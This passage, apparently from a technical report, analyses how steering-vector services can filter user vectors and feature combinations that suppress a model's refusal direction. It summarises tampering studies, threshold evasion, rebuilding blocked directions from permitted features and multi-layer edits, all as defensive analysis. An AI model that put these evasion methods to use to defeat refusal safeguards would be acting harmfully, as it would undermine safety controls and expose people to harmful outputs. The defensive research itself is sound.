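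They used two models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and four harmless behaviours: replying in Spanish, replying in French, writing in lower case and using bold text. For each of the eight model-behaviour pairs, they produced three tampered vectors from different random starting points and averaged the results. They tested every vector on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Three language models judged the replies to harmful prompts by majority vote, with instructions to count incoherent replies as safe.

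| | Untampered vectors | Tampered vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the refusal-suppressing direction | Within 0.10 of zero | 0.22 to 0.59 |
| Harmful compliance rate | Below 0.11 in seven pairs, 0.25 in the eighth | 0.20 to 0.55 |

Harmful compliance rose by 0.19 to 0.51, but the tampering was otherwise hard to notice. The rate at which replies showed the advertised behaviour changed by at most 0.11. In seven pairs the vectors kept roughly their original length, so a length cap would not have singled them out. When the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to look for harmful or tampered entries among 960 altered texts, it flagged 17.

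Aidakhmetov and colleagues then cleaned the tampered vectors by subtracting their component along the refusal direction. They measured the result as a share of the gap between tampered and untampered vectors:

share recovered = (tampered rate − cleaned rate) / (tampered rate − untampered rate)

Cleaning closed about 82% of the gap on average. It lowered harmful compliance by 0.09 to 0.51, with a mean of 0.27, and in three pairs the rate fell to or below that of the untampered vector. The advertised behaviour changed by at most 0.09. Cleaning the untampered vectors had almost no effect, as expected from their small cosines.

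The average includes at least one pair for which cleaning worked poorly. Cleaning lowered compliance by only 0.09 in that pair, which is less than half of its gap, since every pair had a gap of at least 0.19. These figures come from steering applied only while the model read the prompt. In a separate check on two pairs, tampered vectors applied throughout the reply also worked, at lower strengths. A service that steers every word of the reply should test cleaning under those conditions.

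*Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (2026), another study of tampered steering vectors, covers five models and reports that a defence applied while the model runs cut attack success by 80%. The attack in this study was also designed to promote commercial brands, so this figure is not directly comparable with the previous study's.

### How far the adaptive test goes

An attacker who knows the threshold can try to stay below it. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested this on one of the eight pairs, the lower-case vector on Llama, where tampering had the largest effect. They repeated the search for a tampered vector, making three attempts at each of five hard limits on its cosine, from 0.05 to 0.30.

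| Vector | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|
| Untampered | 0.043 |
| Tampered, no limit on cosine | 0.55 |
| Tampered, cosine at most 0.10 | 0.057 |
| Tampered, cosine at most 0.30 | 0.083 |

With a limit of 0.10, the attacker regained only 3% of the lost effect:

(0.057 − 0.043) / (0.55 − 0.043) ≈ 0.03

The figure stayed at or below 9% for all five limits. This suggests that a provider can use a threshold to stop this kind of tampering, even when the attacker adjusts to it.

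The result covers only one behaviour on one model with 8 billion parameters. At the loosest cosine limit, 0.30, the search reached only 0.21, so it provides little evidence about vectors with cosines between 0.21 and 0.30.

The search also could change only a few words in each text, and it had to choose replacements similar to the originals and keep the text readable, so that a person who inspected the text would be deceived. These limits don't apply to a user of an interface that accepts any vector, who doesn't need to deceive a reader and can submit any list of numbers.

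The most serious limitation is that the search maximised cosine with the known refusal-suppressing direction and did not measure harmful compliance during the search. When the team limited the cosine, the objective did not reward other ways of weakening refusal. An attacker who optimised for compliance directly might find a harmful vector with a cosine near zero, which this experiment could have found only by accident.

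### Ordinary vectors that weaken refusal

A vector can weaken refusal even if no one has tampered with it. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for nine behaviours, such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, on six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated each vector as a difference in means and measured compliance with the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, both as written and with two simple jailbreak wordings.

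Steering raised harmful compliance by as much as 57 percentage points and lowered it by as much as 50. The change was usually below 15 points on plain requests but often exceeded 30 with jailbreak wording. The name of a behaviour was a poor guide to its effect. Steering towards sycophancy generally raised harmful compliance, as one might expect, but a vector for coordinating with other AI systems lowered it.

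Li and colleagues checked whether overlap with refusal explained these differences by comparing each vector's cosine with r̂ to the rate at which harmful compliance changed with steering strength. They then cleaned the vectors and measured how much the changes shrank. The second and third columns below come from one of the two jailbreak wordings, and the last column averages all three conditions.

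| Model | Variation explained by the cosine | Extra harmful compliance for each 0.10 of cosine against refusal | Reduction in the effect after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 2% | About 0 points | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B | 87% | 3.7 points | 25% |
| Gemma 7B | 87% | 8.2 points | 15% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85% | 12.5 points | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91% | 18.1 points | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 88% | 19.3 points | 19% |

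The third column applies at a steering coefficient of 1. The vectors had different natural lengths, so part of the increase with model size may come from longer vectors rather than greater sensitivity. Either way, a threshold of 0.10 can be tight enough for one model but too loose for another.

The cosine predicted the effect well in every model except the smallest, and in that model it still predicted well under the other two conditions. Yet removing the overlap reduced the effect by only about a fifth. These results can both be true if the vectors also contain other components that weaken refusal. Suppose each vector's component against a second refusal direction is always twice its component against r̂. The cosine with r̂ then predicts the total effect, but removing the component along r̂ leaves the second component in place. Li and colleagues suggest this explanation, and add that later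 layers may restore a refusal component that the filter removed earlier.

The same explanation accounts for the much better figure of 82% in the study of tampered vectors, where the attacker had deliberately placed the harmful effect along the direction that the filter removed. The harmful effects of ordinary vectors don't tend to lie along that direction, and neither would those of vectors from a user who knew which direction the provider was checking. The 82% is therefore closer to a best case than a typical one. The measures also differ, because Li and colleagues counted falls in harmful compliance as well as rises.

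Even a vector meant to change only formatting can make a model comply with more harmful requests. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, steered three models towards writing in JSON, a structured data format. Without any jailbreak, harmful compliance on Llama 2 7B rose from 0% to 11.5%. A vector meant to reduce unnecessary refusals had a larger effect, raising the rate on Llama 3 8B from 2% to 38.5%. The team found that both kinds of steering changed the first few words of a reply most, where a model usually begins to refuse. They recommend testing safety again whenever the vector, layer or strength changes.

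### Learning a better direction to remove

If the usual refusal direction accounts for only part of the harm, the provider can look for the part of each vector that causes the harm. Li and Kasneci start with a random direction and remove it from the steering vector. They then adjust the direction until the steered model is at least as likely to begin a refusal as the unsteered one, while keeping the intended behaviour nearly the same and not increasing refusals of harmless requests.

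They tested vectors for three behaviours on three models, using plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak. These are the average harmful compliance rates:

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Vector cleaned with the usual refusal direction | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Vector cleaned with a learned direction | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

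Cleaning with the usual direction removed 13%, 45% and 15% of the increase caused by steering. The learned direction removed nearly all of it on Llama and more than all of it on the Qwen models, including under three jailbreak methods that the search had not used. On average, the intended behaviour kept 88% to 113% of its original strength. Refusals of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests rose by at most about 4 points compared with the original vector.

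This method suits a provider that offers a fixed set of vectors better than one that accepts uploads. For the smaller models, the search took about 90 minutes per vector on a data-centre graphics card, which is far too long to run on each request. It also needs examples of the behaviour the vector is meant to produce, and the provider doesn't know what an uploaded vector is for. If the vector is meant to weaken refusal, preserving its intended effect would defeat the provider's purpose.

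Reusing a learned direction saves the time needed to learn a new one but loses much of the benefit. The directions for different behaviours had cosines of 0.24 to 0.84 with one another. When Li and Kasneci averaged the three directions for Qwen 7B and used the average to clean a sycophancy vector, the increase in harmful compliance fell from 10.6 points to 4.7. A direction learned for that vector brought the harmful compliance rate 5.5 points below the unsteered model's. A provider could still add such directions to its blocked subspace, because an upload might contain the same harmful component.

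Removing more directions did not always help. For one vector on Qwen 7B, removing one learned direction turned an increase of 8.9 points into a decrease of 6.8. Removing two gave a decrease of 8.7 but cut the intended effect by more than half, and removing eight gave a decrease of only 6.0. The vectors in this experiment were made for benign purposes, so the results are not evidence that removing one direction would be enough against an adaptive user.

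### Setting the threshold from benign vectors

A filter that rejects vectors needs a threshold loose enough to let most customers' vectors through. The provider can find one by collecting vectors for ordinary uses and calculating their cosines with the refusal direction. In the study by Aidakhmetov and colleagues, all eight untampered vectors had cosines within 0.10, while the least aligned pair of tampered vectors averaged 0.22. Any threshold between those values would have separated the two groups on average.

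Other vectors fall inside that space. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) gives cosines for a persona vector, which changes the character a model adopts. The vector pointed against refusal with a cosine of 0.18 on a Llama model and 0.28 on a Qwen model, while random vectors stayed below 0.05. Three possible thresholds would treat these vectors as follows:

| Vector | Cosine against refusal | Threshold 0.10 | Threshold 0.20 | Threshold 0.30 |
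|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language and formatting | Up to 0.10 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Persona, Llama | 0.18 | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Tampered, least aligned pair | 0.22 | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Persona, Qwen | 0.28 | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Tampered, most aligned pair | 0.59 | Reject | Reject | Reject |

No threshold in the table accepts both persona vectors and rejects all the tampered ones. Rejecting a persona vector may be right if it points against the refusal directions, since it could also weaken refusal. But a provider that promises customers control over a model's character will have to reject some of the vectors they submit or remove their components along the refusal directions.

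Eight vectors are also too few to set a threshold with confidence. Suppose the provider draws n vectors at random from those its customers use and sets the threshold at the highest cosine it finds. It can be 95% confident that at most a share p of all customers' vectors exceed that threshold, where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For n = 8, p is about 31%. To bring p down to 1%, the provider needs about 300 vectors. The sample should cover the kinds of steering that customers use, because the provider would learn little about personas from 300 formatting vectors.

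The provider must also find the cosine at which harmful compliance starts to rise. It can take benign vectors at the maximum permitted strength, add increasing amounts of the refusal-suppressing direction, and measure compliance at each step. If compliance starts to rise at a cosine of 0.18 and 99% of benign vectors fall below 0.12, a threshold of 0.12 or slightly more is reasonable. If the benign and harmful ranges overlap, every threshold will either reject useful vectors or accept harmful ones. It is then better to clean the vectors and reject only extreme cases.

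As with features, the threshold has to rise with the number of blocked directions. Joad and colleagues found that refusal directions calculated from different prompts can differ widely, so the same uploaded vector could pass with one choice of r̂ and fail with another. The provider should therefore recalculate the benign cosines whenever it changes the blocked subspace.

### Checking at the layer where the vector is added

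The refusal direction changes from layer to layer as the model adds to the residual stream, so the filter must use the direction for the layer where the software inserts the user's vector. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses a separate refusal direction for each layer, and Li and colleagues also cleaned each vector with the direction from its own layer.

Suppose the refusal directions at layers 10 and 20 have a cosine of 0.6. A user submits a vector for layer 20, but the filter cleans it with the direction from layer 10. The cleaned vector is perpendicular to the layer-10 direction, yet its cosine with the layer-20 direction can still be as high as

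√(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8

The filter would compute a cosine of zero for a vector that pushes strongly against refusal. A service that lets users choose among ten layers needs ten blocked subspaces and a threshold for each. If a user steers at several layers in one request, the filter has to check all the vectors before the model runs.

The check should also come last, after the software has applied the coefficient, added any other vectors the user selected and rescaled the result. Otherwise the vector that enters the model may differ from the one the provider approved.

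Even at the correct layer, the filter controls only what enters the residual stream, so the provider still has to measure how often the model complies with harmful requests when steered with cleaned vectors.

### Edits that do not add a fixed vector

The rules so far apply when the user submits one vector and the software adds the same amount of it to every activation. Some interfaces also offer operations in which the amount depends on the activation, so the provider cannot calculate that amount in advance.

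Directional ablation is the most important example. For a user's direction v̂ of length 1, it changes the activation by

−(v̂ · x) v̂

The provider can check the direction v̂, but the check must match both the refusal direction and its opposite. Removing either one makes the same change, because replacing v̂ with −v̂ reverses two signs in the formula and the two reversals cancel. A check that matched only one of them would let a user submit the other and get the same result.

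A length cap doesn't work for ablation either, because v̂ always has length 1 and the size of the change depends on the activation x. Suppose the provider normally allows vectors with length up to 10 and cosine up to 0.10 with r̂, which limits the push along r̂ to 1. A v̂ with a cosine of 0.10 passes this check. But if x has a component of 30 along v̂, ablation changes the refusal component by 3, three times the limit.

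Clamping sets the activation's component along v̂ to a chosen value t:

x → x + (t − v̂ · x) v̂

The JSON steering that Xiong and colleagues tested works this way, with t set to the average component on prompts that ask for JSON. Clamping pushes the activation along v̂ when v̂ · x is below t and in the opposite direction when it is above t, so the push can reverse from one token to the next. Clamping also needs a two-sided check and a limit on the size of t − v̂ · x at every token.

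Other edits take effect only under certain conditions. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) describes a safety method that calculates

max(0, r̂ · (x − m)) r̂

where m is the average activation on neutral inputs. The result is zero for inputs that appear safe and grows with the activation's component along r̂ for the rest. The researchers designed it as a defence, but a user-defined edit with the same kind of condition could do nothing on harmless prompts and a great deal on harmful ones. A provider that tested such an edit only on harmless prompts would see no change.

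*Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) rotates activations instead of adding a steering vector to them. The change differs for each activation, so the provider has no single direction to compare with r̂.

One rule can cover all of these operations. The software records the activation before the edit (x) and after it (x′), and cleans the difference:

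Δ = x′ − x

x′ → x + Δ − (u₁ · Δ)u₁ − (u₂ · Δ)u₂ − …

If the user tries to ablate a direction inside the blocked subspace, the entire change to the activation, Δ, lies in that subspace, so the software restores the original activation. A rotation still takes effect outside the blocked subspace. The provider can cap the length of Δ in the same step, which limits the size of ablation and clamping edits that would otherwise have no limit.

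The calculation has to run for every token instead of once per request, but it adds little compute. With five blocked directions in a model with 4,096 dimensions, it takes about 40,000 multiplications per token, while a model with 8 billion parameters already does roughly 8 billion. The rule follows from the same geometry as cleaning a vector, but the studies above tested cleaning only on fixed vectors, so a provider would need to measure harmful compliance for each operation it offers.

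This check also works only when users edit the residual stream at layers the provider monitors. A service that runs users' code inside the model, as NDIF does, may let them change attention or the model's parameters. The provider would then have to restrict what the code can do, or monitor the residual stream at every later layer.

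## Whether permitted features can rebuild a blocked direction

On a menu service, users can add several permitted features, and the sum may point along a direction the provider meant to block. If users can choose any coefficients and any number of features, a combination that rebuilds the blocked direction almost always exists. The limits the provider sets determine whether users can apply it.

### Why the remaining features still span the space

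Take three vectors of length 1 in a plane, spaced 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose d₁ is a refusal feature and the provider removes it. The other two add up to (−1, 0), so

d₁ = −d₂ − d₃

A user who wants to weaken refusal needs the opposite vector, −d₁, which equals d₂ + d₃. Each of these permitted features has a cosine of −0.5 with the refusal direction, but their sum has a cosine of −1.

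Any two vectors in a plane can be combined to reach every point in it, unless they lie on the same line. Similarly, 4,096 vectors can reach every point in a 4,096-dimensional space, or span it, if none of them is a combination of the others. A dictionary of 65,536 features has 16 times that many vectors. *Full Spark Frames* (Alexeev, Cahill and Mixon, 2011) explains that if the vectors are random, any 4,096 of them span the space with probability one. The provider could then delete 61,440 features, or 94% of the dictionary, and users could still rebuild every deleted one from the rest.

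The permitted features in a real dictionary might not span the whole space. A provider can check this with a standard rank calculation. Alexeev and colleagues proved that testing whether every subset of the minimum size spans the space is computationally hard, but the provider needs to test only the set it plans to offer. To prevent any push along a refusal direction by deletion alone, the provider would have to delete every feature with a component along that direction, which in practice means nearly all of them.

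A spanning set guarantees that suitable coefficients exist, but they might be too large for the provider's caps. A quantity called leverage, which Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, calculate for published dictionaries, helps to settle this. Each feature has a leverage between 0 and 1. If it is 1, no combination of the other features can rebuild that feature. The leverages add up to the number of dimensions, so the average in this example is 4,096/65,536, or 1/16. If a removed feature has leverage h, the smallest sum of squared coefficients that rebuilds it from the others is

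h / (1 − h)

Each of the three vectors in the plane has a leverage of 2/3, so the formula gives 2, which matches the sum of the squares of the two coefficients of −1. For a leverage of 1/16, the formula gives 1/15. If that sum is spread over the 65,535 remaining features, a typical coefficient is only about 0.001 in size. Capping each coefficient therefore does little if users can adjust the whole dictionary at once.

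### The largest push under per-feature caps

Limits on coefficients and on the number of features do reduce how far a user can push along a refusal direction r̂. Suppose every feature has a direction of length 1. Let cᵢ be its cosine with r̂ and aᵢ the cap on its coefficient, so that αᵢ must lie between −aᵢ and aᵢ. The push of the combined edit is

α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + …

No term can be larger than aᵢ|cᵢ|, and the choice of one coefficient does not restrict the others. The largest possible push is therefore

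a₁|c₁| + a₂|c₂| + …

This is an exact maximum, because it occurs when every coefficient is at its cap and all the terms have the same sign.

Suppose three features have caps of 4, 10 and 12 and cosines of 0.05, −0.08 and 0.02. Their largest pushes are 0.20, 0.80 and 0.24. If the provider permits a push of at most 1, each feature stays within the limit alone, but together they can reach 1.24.

A provider can run this calculation as an audit before launch. It needs one dot product per feature, or about 270 million multiplications for the dictionary above, which is a small job for a laptop. The provider then sorts the products aᵢ|cᵢ| and applies its other limits:

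- If users can adjust at most m features, it adds only the m largest products.
- If users can only turn features up, it counts only features with negative cosines, since the others would strengthen refusal. In the example above, that leaves 0.80.
- If the provider also caps the length of the total edit at L, the push cannot exceed L.

If there are several refusal directions, the provider can repeat the audit for each one. It can also replace |cᵢ| with the feature's overlap with the whole blocked subspace. This gives a safe upper limit, but the limit may be too high because the features can push in different directions within the subspace.

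The audit shows that capping each feature separately does not limit their combined push. The rule |α| ≤ P/s keeps any one feature within the permitted push P, but ten features together could reach 10P. Dividing every cap by ten would solve this but severely restrict customers. With P = 1, the limit for a feature with an overlap of 0.25 would fall from 4 to 0.4, even for a customer who used no other feature.

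### A dictionary of random directions

A random dictionary shows how quickly small overlaps add up. If the dictionary has 65,536 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, their cosines with r̂ are approximately normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.016, by a classical result set out in *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010). A cosine of 0.10 is more than six standard deviations from zero, so the chance that any feature in the dictionary fails a threshold of 0.10 is about one in 100,000.

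The ten best-aligned features have cosines near 0.06. If a user adds them in equal amounts, their components along r̂ add up to about 0.6. The remaining parts are nearly perpendicular to one another, so their combined length is about √10, or 3.16. The cosine of the sum is

0.6 / √(0.6² + 3.16²) ≈ 0.19

Every feature passes the threshold and the sum fails it. On average, three features are already enough to exceed 0.10.

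For the best 200 features, the average cosine is lower, at about 0.0507, but the components add up to 10.1. The perpendicular parts have a combined length of about √200, or 14.1, which gives

10.1 / √(10.1² + 14.1²) ≈ 0.58

The table shows the largest push possible when every coefficient is capped at 1. If users can set negative coefficients, the calculation uses the features with the largest cosines of either sign. If they can only turn features up, it uses those that point against the refusal direction.

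| Features allowed at once | Push, either sign | Cosine of total | Push, turning up only | Cosine of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| 200 | 10.1 | 0.58 | 9.5 | 0.56 |
| No limit | 817 | 0.95 | 408 | 0.91 |

Limiting the number of features helps far more than only letting users turn features up. About half of the random features point against refusal, so a user with that restriction still has more than 32,000 to choose from.

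A cap on total length also helps, but not enough. A length cap of 10 and a threshold of 0.10 should limit the push along the blocked direction to 1, but the best 200 features could still give a push of 5.8. Checking features one at a time therefore lets through nearly six times the intended amount.

A limit on how many features a customer can combine could replace a check on the summed vector only if the limit were very strict. In this example, the provider would have to allow at most two features at once, too few for a customer who wants to adjust tone, length and subject together. The limit also would not work on a service that accepts uploaded vectors, because a single uploaded vector can already be the sum of any number of features.

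### How real dictionaries differ

Real dictionaries differ from random ones, so the provider has to run the audit on its own dictionary. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 published matrices, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the layers of a language model. In all 40, leverage was less even than in a random matrix of the same shape, with a spread of 0.09 to 0.47 compared with 0.005 to 0.02. Autoencoders trained on a model with random weights came out close to the random matrices, so the unevenness reflects what the language model had learned. Some removed features will therefore be harder to rebuild than the average of 1/16 suggests, and others easier.

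Features also cluster. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, the cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour was usually well above the level expected by chance. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 features had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. In the one dictionary the researchers examined more closely, these neighbours were dead, meaning they did not activate on more than 250 million tokens of text. A user can still steer with a dead feature's direction, but a blocklist based on activity will never include it. The provider can remove all dead features from the menu, since customers have no use for them.

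Refusal directions are easy to rebuild from a full dictionary. For each of 11 kinds of refusal, Joad and colleagues added up the top-ranked refusal features, weighted by how active they were, and compared the result with the refusal direction. The average cosine similarities were between 0.85 and 0.97. A sensible blocklist would remove those features first, so the provider needs to know how closely the remaining features can rebuild the direction.

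*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* describes a test that a provider could adapt. The researchers trained two sparse autoencoders for Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one on web text and one on chat conversations, each with 32,768 features. They used linear regression to find the weighted sum of a fixed number of features that came closest to the refusal direction. More than 32 features from the web-text autoencoder were needed to approximate the direction better than a single feature from the chat autoencoder. The difference is large, although the test used a very small model and only one autoencoder per dataset.

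A provider could run the same regression on the features left after it applies its blocklist, using its own caps and feature limit. If a few permitted features can be combined to approximate the refusal direction closely, the blocklist is too short. The comparison also suggests that blocking features should be more effective than limiting their number when a dictionary concentrates refusal in a few features, and less effective when refusal is spread over many.

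Limits on sign, such as only letting users turn features up, are harder to assess. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) studied a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in Gemma 2 2B. Of the features active on the prompts used to compute it, 51.2% were more active on the prompts that showed the opposite behaviour. A faithful copy of the vector would therefore need many negative coefficients, which this limit would forbid. But Mayne and colleagues also found two features with a cosine of −0.82, so turning one up has 82% of the effect, along the other's direction, of turning the other down by the same amount.

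A set of vectors positively spans a space if sums with no negative coefficients can reach every point. According to *On the computation of the cosine measure in high dimensions* (2025), this is equivalent to the set having a cosine measure above zero, meaning that every direction has a positive cosine with at least one vector in the set. The three vectors in the plane pass this test. After the provider removes d₁, the other two fail it, but their sum is still exactly the direction that suppresses refusal. A failed test therefore doesn't show that this direction is blocked, so the provider should check directly whether the remaining vectors can produce it.

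### Checking the total edit

Since the model receives only the sum of the user's edits, the provider should apply its cosine threshold to that sum:

v = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + …

The sum should include any uploaded vector as well as features from the menu. In the random example, this check would reject the best ten features together at a threshold of 0.10, although each would pass alone.

Checking the sum of the features should restrict ordinary customers very little. If someone picks ten random features for reasons unrelated to refusal, some will point slightly towards refusal and others slightly away. Their sum is also a random direction, with a typical cosine of 0.016 with the refusal direction. Checking the sum can be less restrictive than checking each feature, because it allows combinations in which one feature's refusal component cancels another's.

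The provider should check how far the combined steering vector pushes along the blocked direction, as well as its cosine with that direction. Adding features unrelated to refusal makes the vector longer, which lowers the cosine but leaves the push unchanged.

Cleaning is simpler than rejection here, because cleaning a sum gives the same result as cleaning each part and then adding:

clean(α₁d₁ + α₂d₂) = α₁ clean(d₁) + α₂ clean(d₂)

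The provider can therefore clean every vector in the dictionary once, before launch. No combination of the cleaned features can then have a component in the blocked subspace at the layer where the software adds it. In the two-dimensional example, cleaning d₂ and d₃ against d₁ leaves (0, 0.87) and (0, −0.87). Their sum is zero, and every other combination of them also has a first entry of zero.

Removing the blocked subspace from the permitted features would hardly change most of them. A feature with a cosine of 0.06 to that subspace keeps 99.8% of its length. The provider can delete the few features that lose most of their length, since what remains may no longer match the label. It still has to remove the blocked subspace from uploaded vectors when they arrive, and from the dictionary again whenever it adds a direction to that subspace.

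### Edits spread over several layers

All of this assumes that the edits enter the residual stream at one layer. If a user adds v₁ at layer 10 and v₂ at layer 20, the layers in between read the altered stream and write something different from what they would have written otherwise. The total change after the second edit is

v₁ + v₂ + (change in what the layers in between wrote)

The last term depends on the prompt, so the provider cannot calculate it from the two vectors alone.

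Suppose activations have two entries, and the refusal direction is (1, 0) at both layers where the user adds a vector. A layer in between subtracts half of the second entry from the first. The user adds (0, 4) before that layer and (−1, 10) after it. The first vector is perpendicular to the refusal direction, and the second has a cosine of about −0.0995 with it. The sum of the two vectors has a refusal component of −1, but the layer in between subtracts another 2, which is half of the 4, so the refusal component falls by 3 in total.

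Real models compute refusal partly from earlier features, such as the harmful-subject features that Yeo and colleagues studied. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a preliminary study of Gemma 2 2B, used sparse autoencoders to investigate how the model generates its refusal direction from the prompt.

Spreading edits over layers can also make them more effective. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding the vectors for different behaviours at separate layers was workable, but adding them together as one vector failed. Edits that pass a check on their plain sum could therefore still be unsafe when a user spreads them over layers.

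Allowing steering at only one layer prevents pushes from adding up across layers. A provider that allows steering at several layers can instead limit the sum of the push sizes in each request. With ten layers and a total limit of 1, a user could push by 0.1 at each layer or by 1 at a single layer. This limits what the user adds directly, but not how later layers process it.

To measure the indirect part, the provider can run the model on the same prompt and reply with and without the edits, then compare the refusal components at every later layer. The reply has to be identical in both runs because different wording would also change the activations. This roughly doubles the computation, so it suits an audit of common combinations better than a check on every request.

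Links between features in different layers could help the provider choose which features to audit. *CircuitSteer* (2026) links a feature in one layer to a feature in the next if the two are active on the same inputs and have similar directions. The provider could follow these links backwards from each blocked feature and test the earlier features they lead to. The links only approximate cause and effect, and this search would miss an earlier feature that influences refusal but has a quite different direction.

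### Rebuilding the effect without the vector

A user doesn't need to rebuild a refusal vector if a different vector has the same effect. Joad and colleagues compared refusal directions and found that they had mostly the same effect under strong steering.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a reason to expect that permitted features can reproduce the effect of a blocked direction. Many changes to an activation have almost no effect on the model's output, at least when they are small. Adding one of these changes to a steering vector gives a different vector that produces nearly the same behaviour, and there are infinitely many such vectors.

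The test of this idea used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B and covered five traits, such as formality and politeness, but not refusal. For each trait, one vector was calculated as a difference in means and another by principal component analysis. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their average effects differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations in every case. The test compared the two sets of steered replies with each other, so two vectors that both had little effect would pass. That may explain the pair with a cosine of −0.54, since two vectors that point in largely opposite directions should not normally make text equally positive.

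The feature audit is therefore good evidence about the blocked directions but weak evidence about harmful compliance. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that the features that most often weakened refusals in Llama 3.1 8B had cosine similarities near zero with the refusal direction.

Researchers do not appear to have published a test of whether users can rebuild the refusal direction from the features that remain in a dictionary after its refusal features are removed. In the closest study, *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) held a set of refusal features at high values, which made a model refuse harmful prompts that it would otherwise have answered. They then searched for other changes to the activations that would undo the refusal while leaving those features nearly unchanged. The refusals disappeared for 23 of 24 prompts from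 one benchmark and all 43 from another, though only about half of the replies resembled the model's original answers.

Cui and colleagues had full access to the model, could add any vector, and searched separately for each prompt. A user who can only combine permitted features from a menu, under caps, has much less freedom, so these rates are probably too high for that case. Most of the effect came from the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild, and little came from changes in the other features. A provider that monitors only feature activity could therefore miss such a change. Checking the vector itself would at least measure its length and its component along each known refusal direction.

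## Directions the provider has not identified

A projection filter compares a steering vector with the refusal directions the provider has found. Other directions can also weaken refusal, including random ones and features with harmless labels, and a customer can come across them by accident.

### Steering with random vectors and ordinary features

Korznikov and colleagues steered open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Falcon families, and gave them the 100 harmful prompts in JailbreakBench. Each steering vector was either a random direction or one of 1,000 features sampled from the autoencoder that Goodfire published for Llama 3.1 8B.

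In the February 2026 version of the paper, random steering raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model. The range in the first version, from September 2025, was 2% to 27%.

Another language model judged the replies and was instructed to count incoherent ones as safe, so gibberish should not have inflated the rates. Human annotators agreed with the judge on 94 of 100 replies it had called harmful.

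Of the 1,000 features, 817 made Llama 3.1 8B answer at least one prompt that it would otherwise have refused. The judge could have misclassified the answer when a feature had only one, but at an error rate of 6%, this would remove only about 50 features. No feature made the model answer more than 35 of the 100 prompts.

The paper gives two figures for the number of features that worked on five or more prompts, 353 and 668. The 668 figure comes from the first version, in which the strongest feature worked on 49 prompts. It is inconsistent with the later maximum of 35, so 353 is almost certainly the current figure. On the same model, 387 of 1,000 random vectors worked on five or more prompts. By that count, features are no more dangerous than random directions. In the first version, however, features scored two to four percentage points higher than random directions when both were tested under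 matched conditions on a single prompt.

Vectors aimed at a behaviour close to refusal weaken refusal much more than random vectors do. Xiong and colleagues steered models to be more compliant with ordinary requests, then tested them on SORRY-Bench, a second set of harmful prompts. The refusal rate fell from 86% to 30% on Llama 3 8B and from 90% to 68% on Gemma 7B. A projection filter has a reasonable chance of catching a vector like that, but little chance of catching a random one.

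The layer also matters. In the first version of their paper, Korznikov and colleagues found that random steering of Llama 3 8B affected refusal much less in late layers than in early or middle ones, but this is weak evidence because they tested only one prompt. Arad and colleagues found that the features with the most direct effect on the output are mostly in the last third of the model, so a provider that offers steering only at a single late layer might lose less usefulness than it expects.

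### What this means for screening features

A provider could screen its dictionary by steering with each feature and removing any that makes the model answer a harmful prompt. If the sample is typical, this would remove 82% of the features, shrinking a dictionary of 65,536 to about 12,000. Removing only the features that worked on five or more prompts would keep 65% of the dictionary but leave in many that work on fewer.

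A feature's success on one prompt also predicted little about its success on others. Korznikov and colleagues took features that had worked on a prompt from one category of harm, such as fraud, and calculated how often those features worked on a prompt from another. The rate was often barely above the average for the second category. Features that worked on the hardest categories were slightly more likely to work on the easier ones, and the team found no other pattern.

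A screening test therefore needs many prompts. If a feature works on a share p of harmful prompts, and the provider tests it on n prompts drawn at random, the chance of missing it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of prompts on which the feature works | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|
| 35% | 7 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The provider should remove the strongest features, which are easy to find. The weaker ones take much more testing. Testing 65,536 features on 299 prompts each requires about 20 million replies, at one steering strength and in one direction. If steering with a feature causes no failures on 100 prompts, it could still cause them on up to 3% of similar prompts, at 95% confidence. This limit applies to real use only if the provider's prompts resemble the ones its users will send.

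Poor generalisation gives some protection against accidents, because a customer who turns up a feature for tone is unlikely to ask one of the few questions on which it fails. It protects less against someone who wants a particular answer and keeps trying. Suppose each feature has a 5% chance of working on a given request, independently of the others. After 20 features, the chance that at least one has worked is

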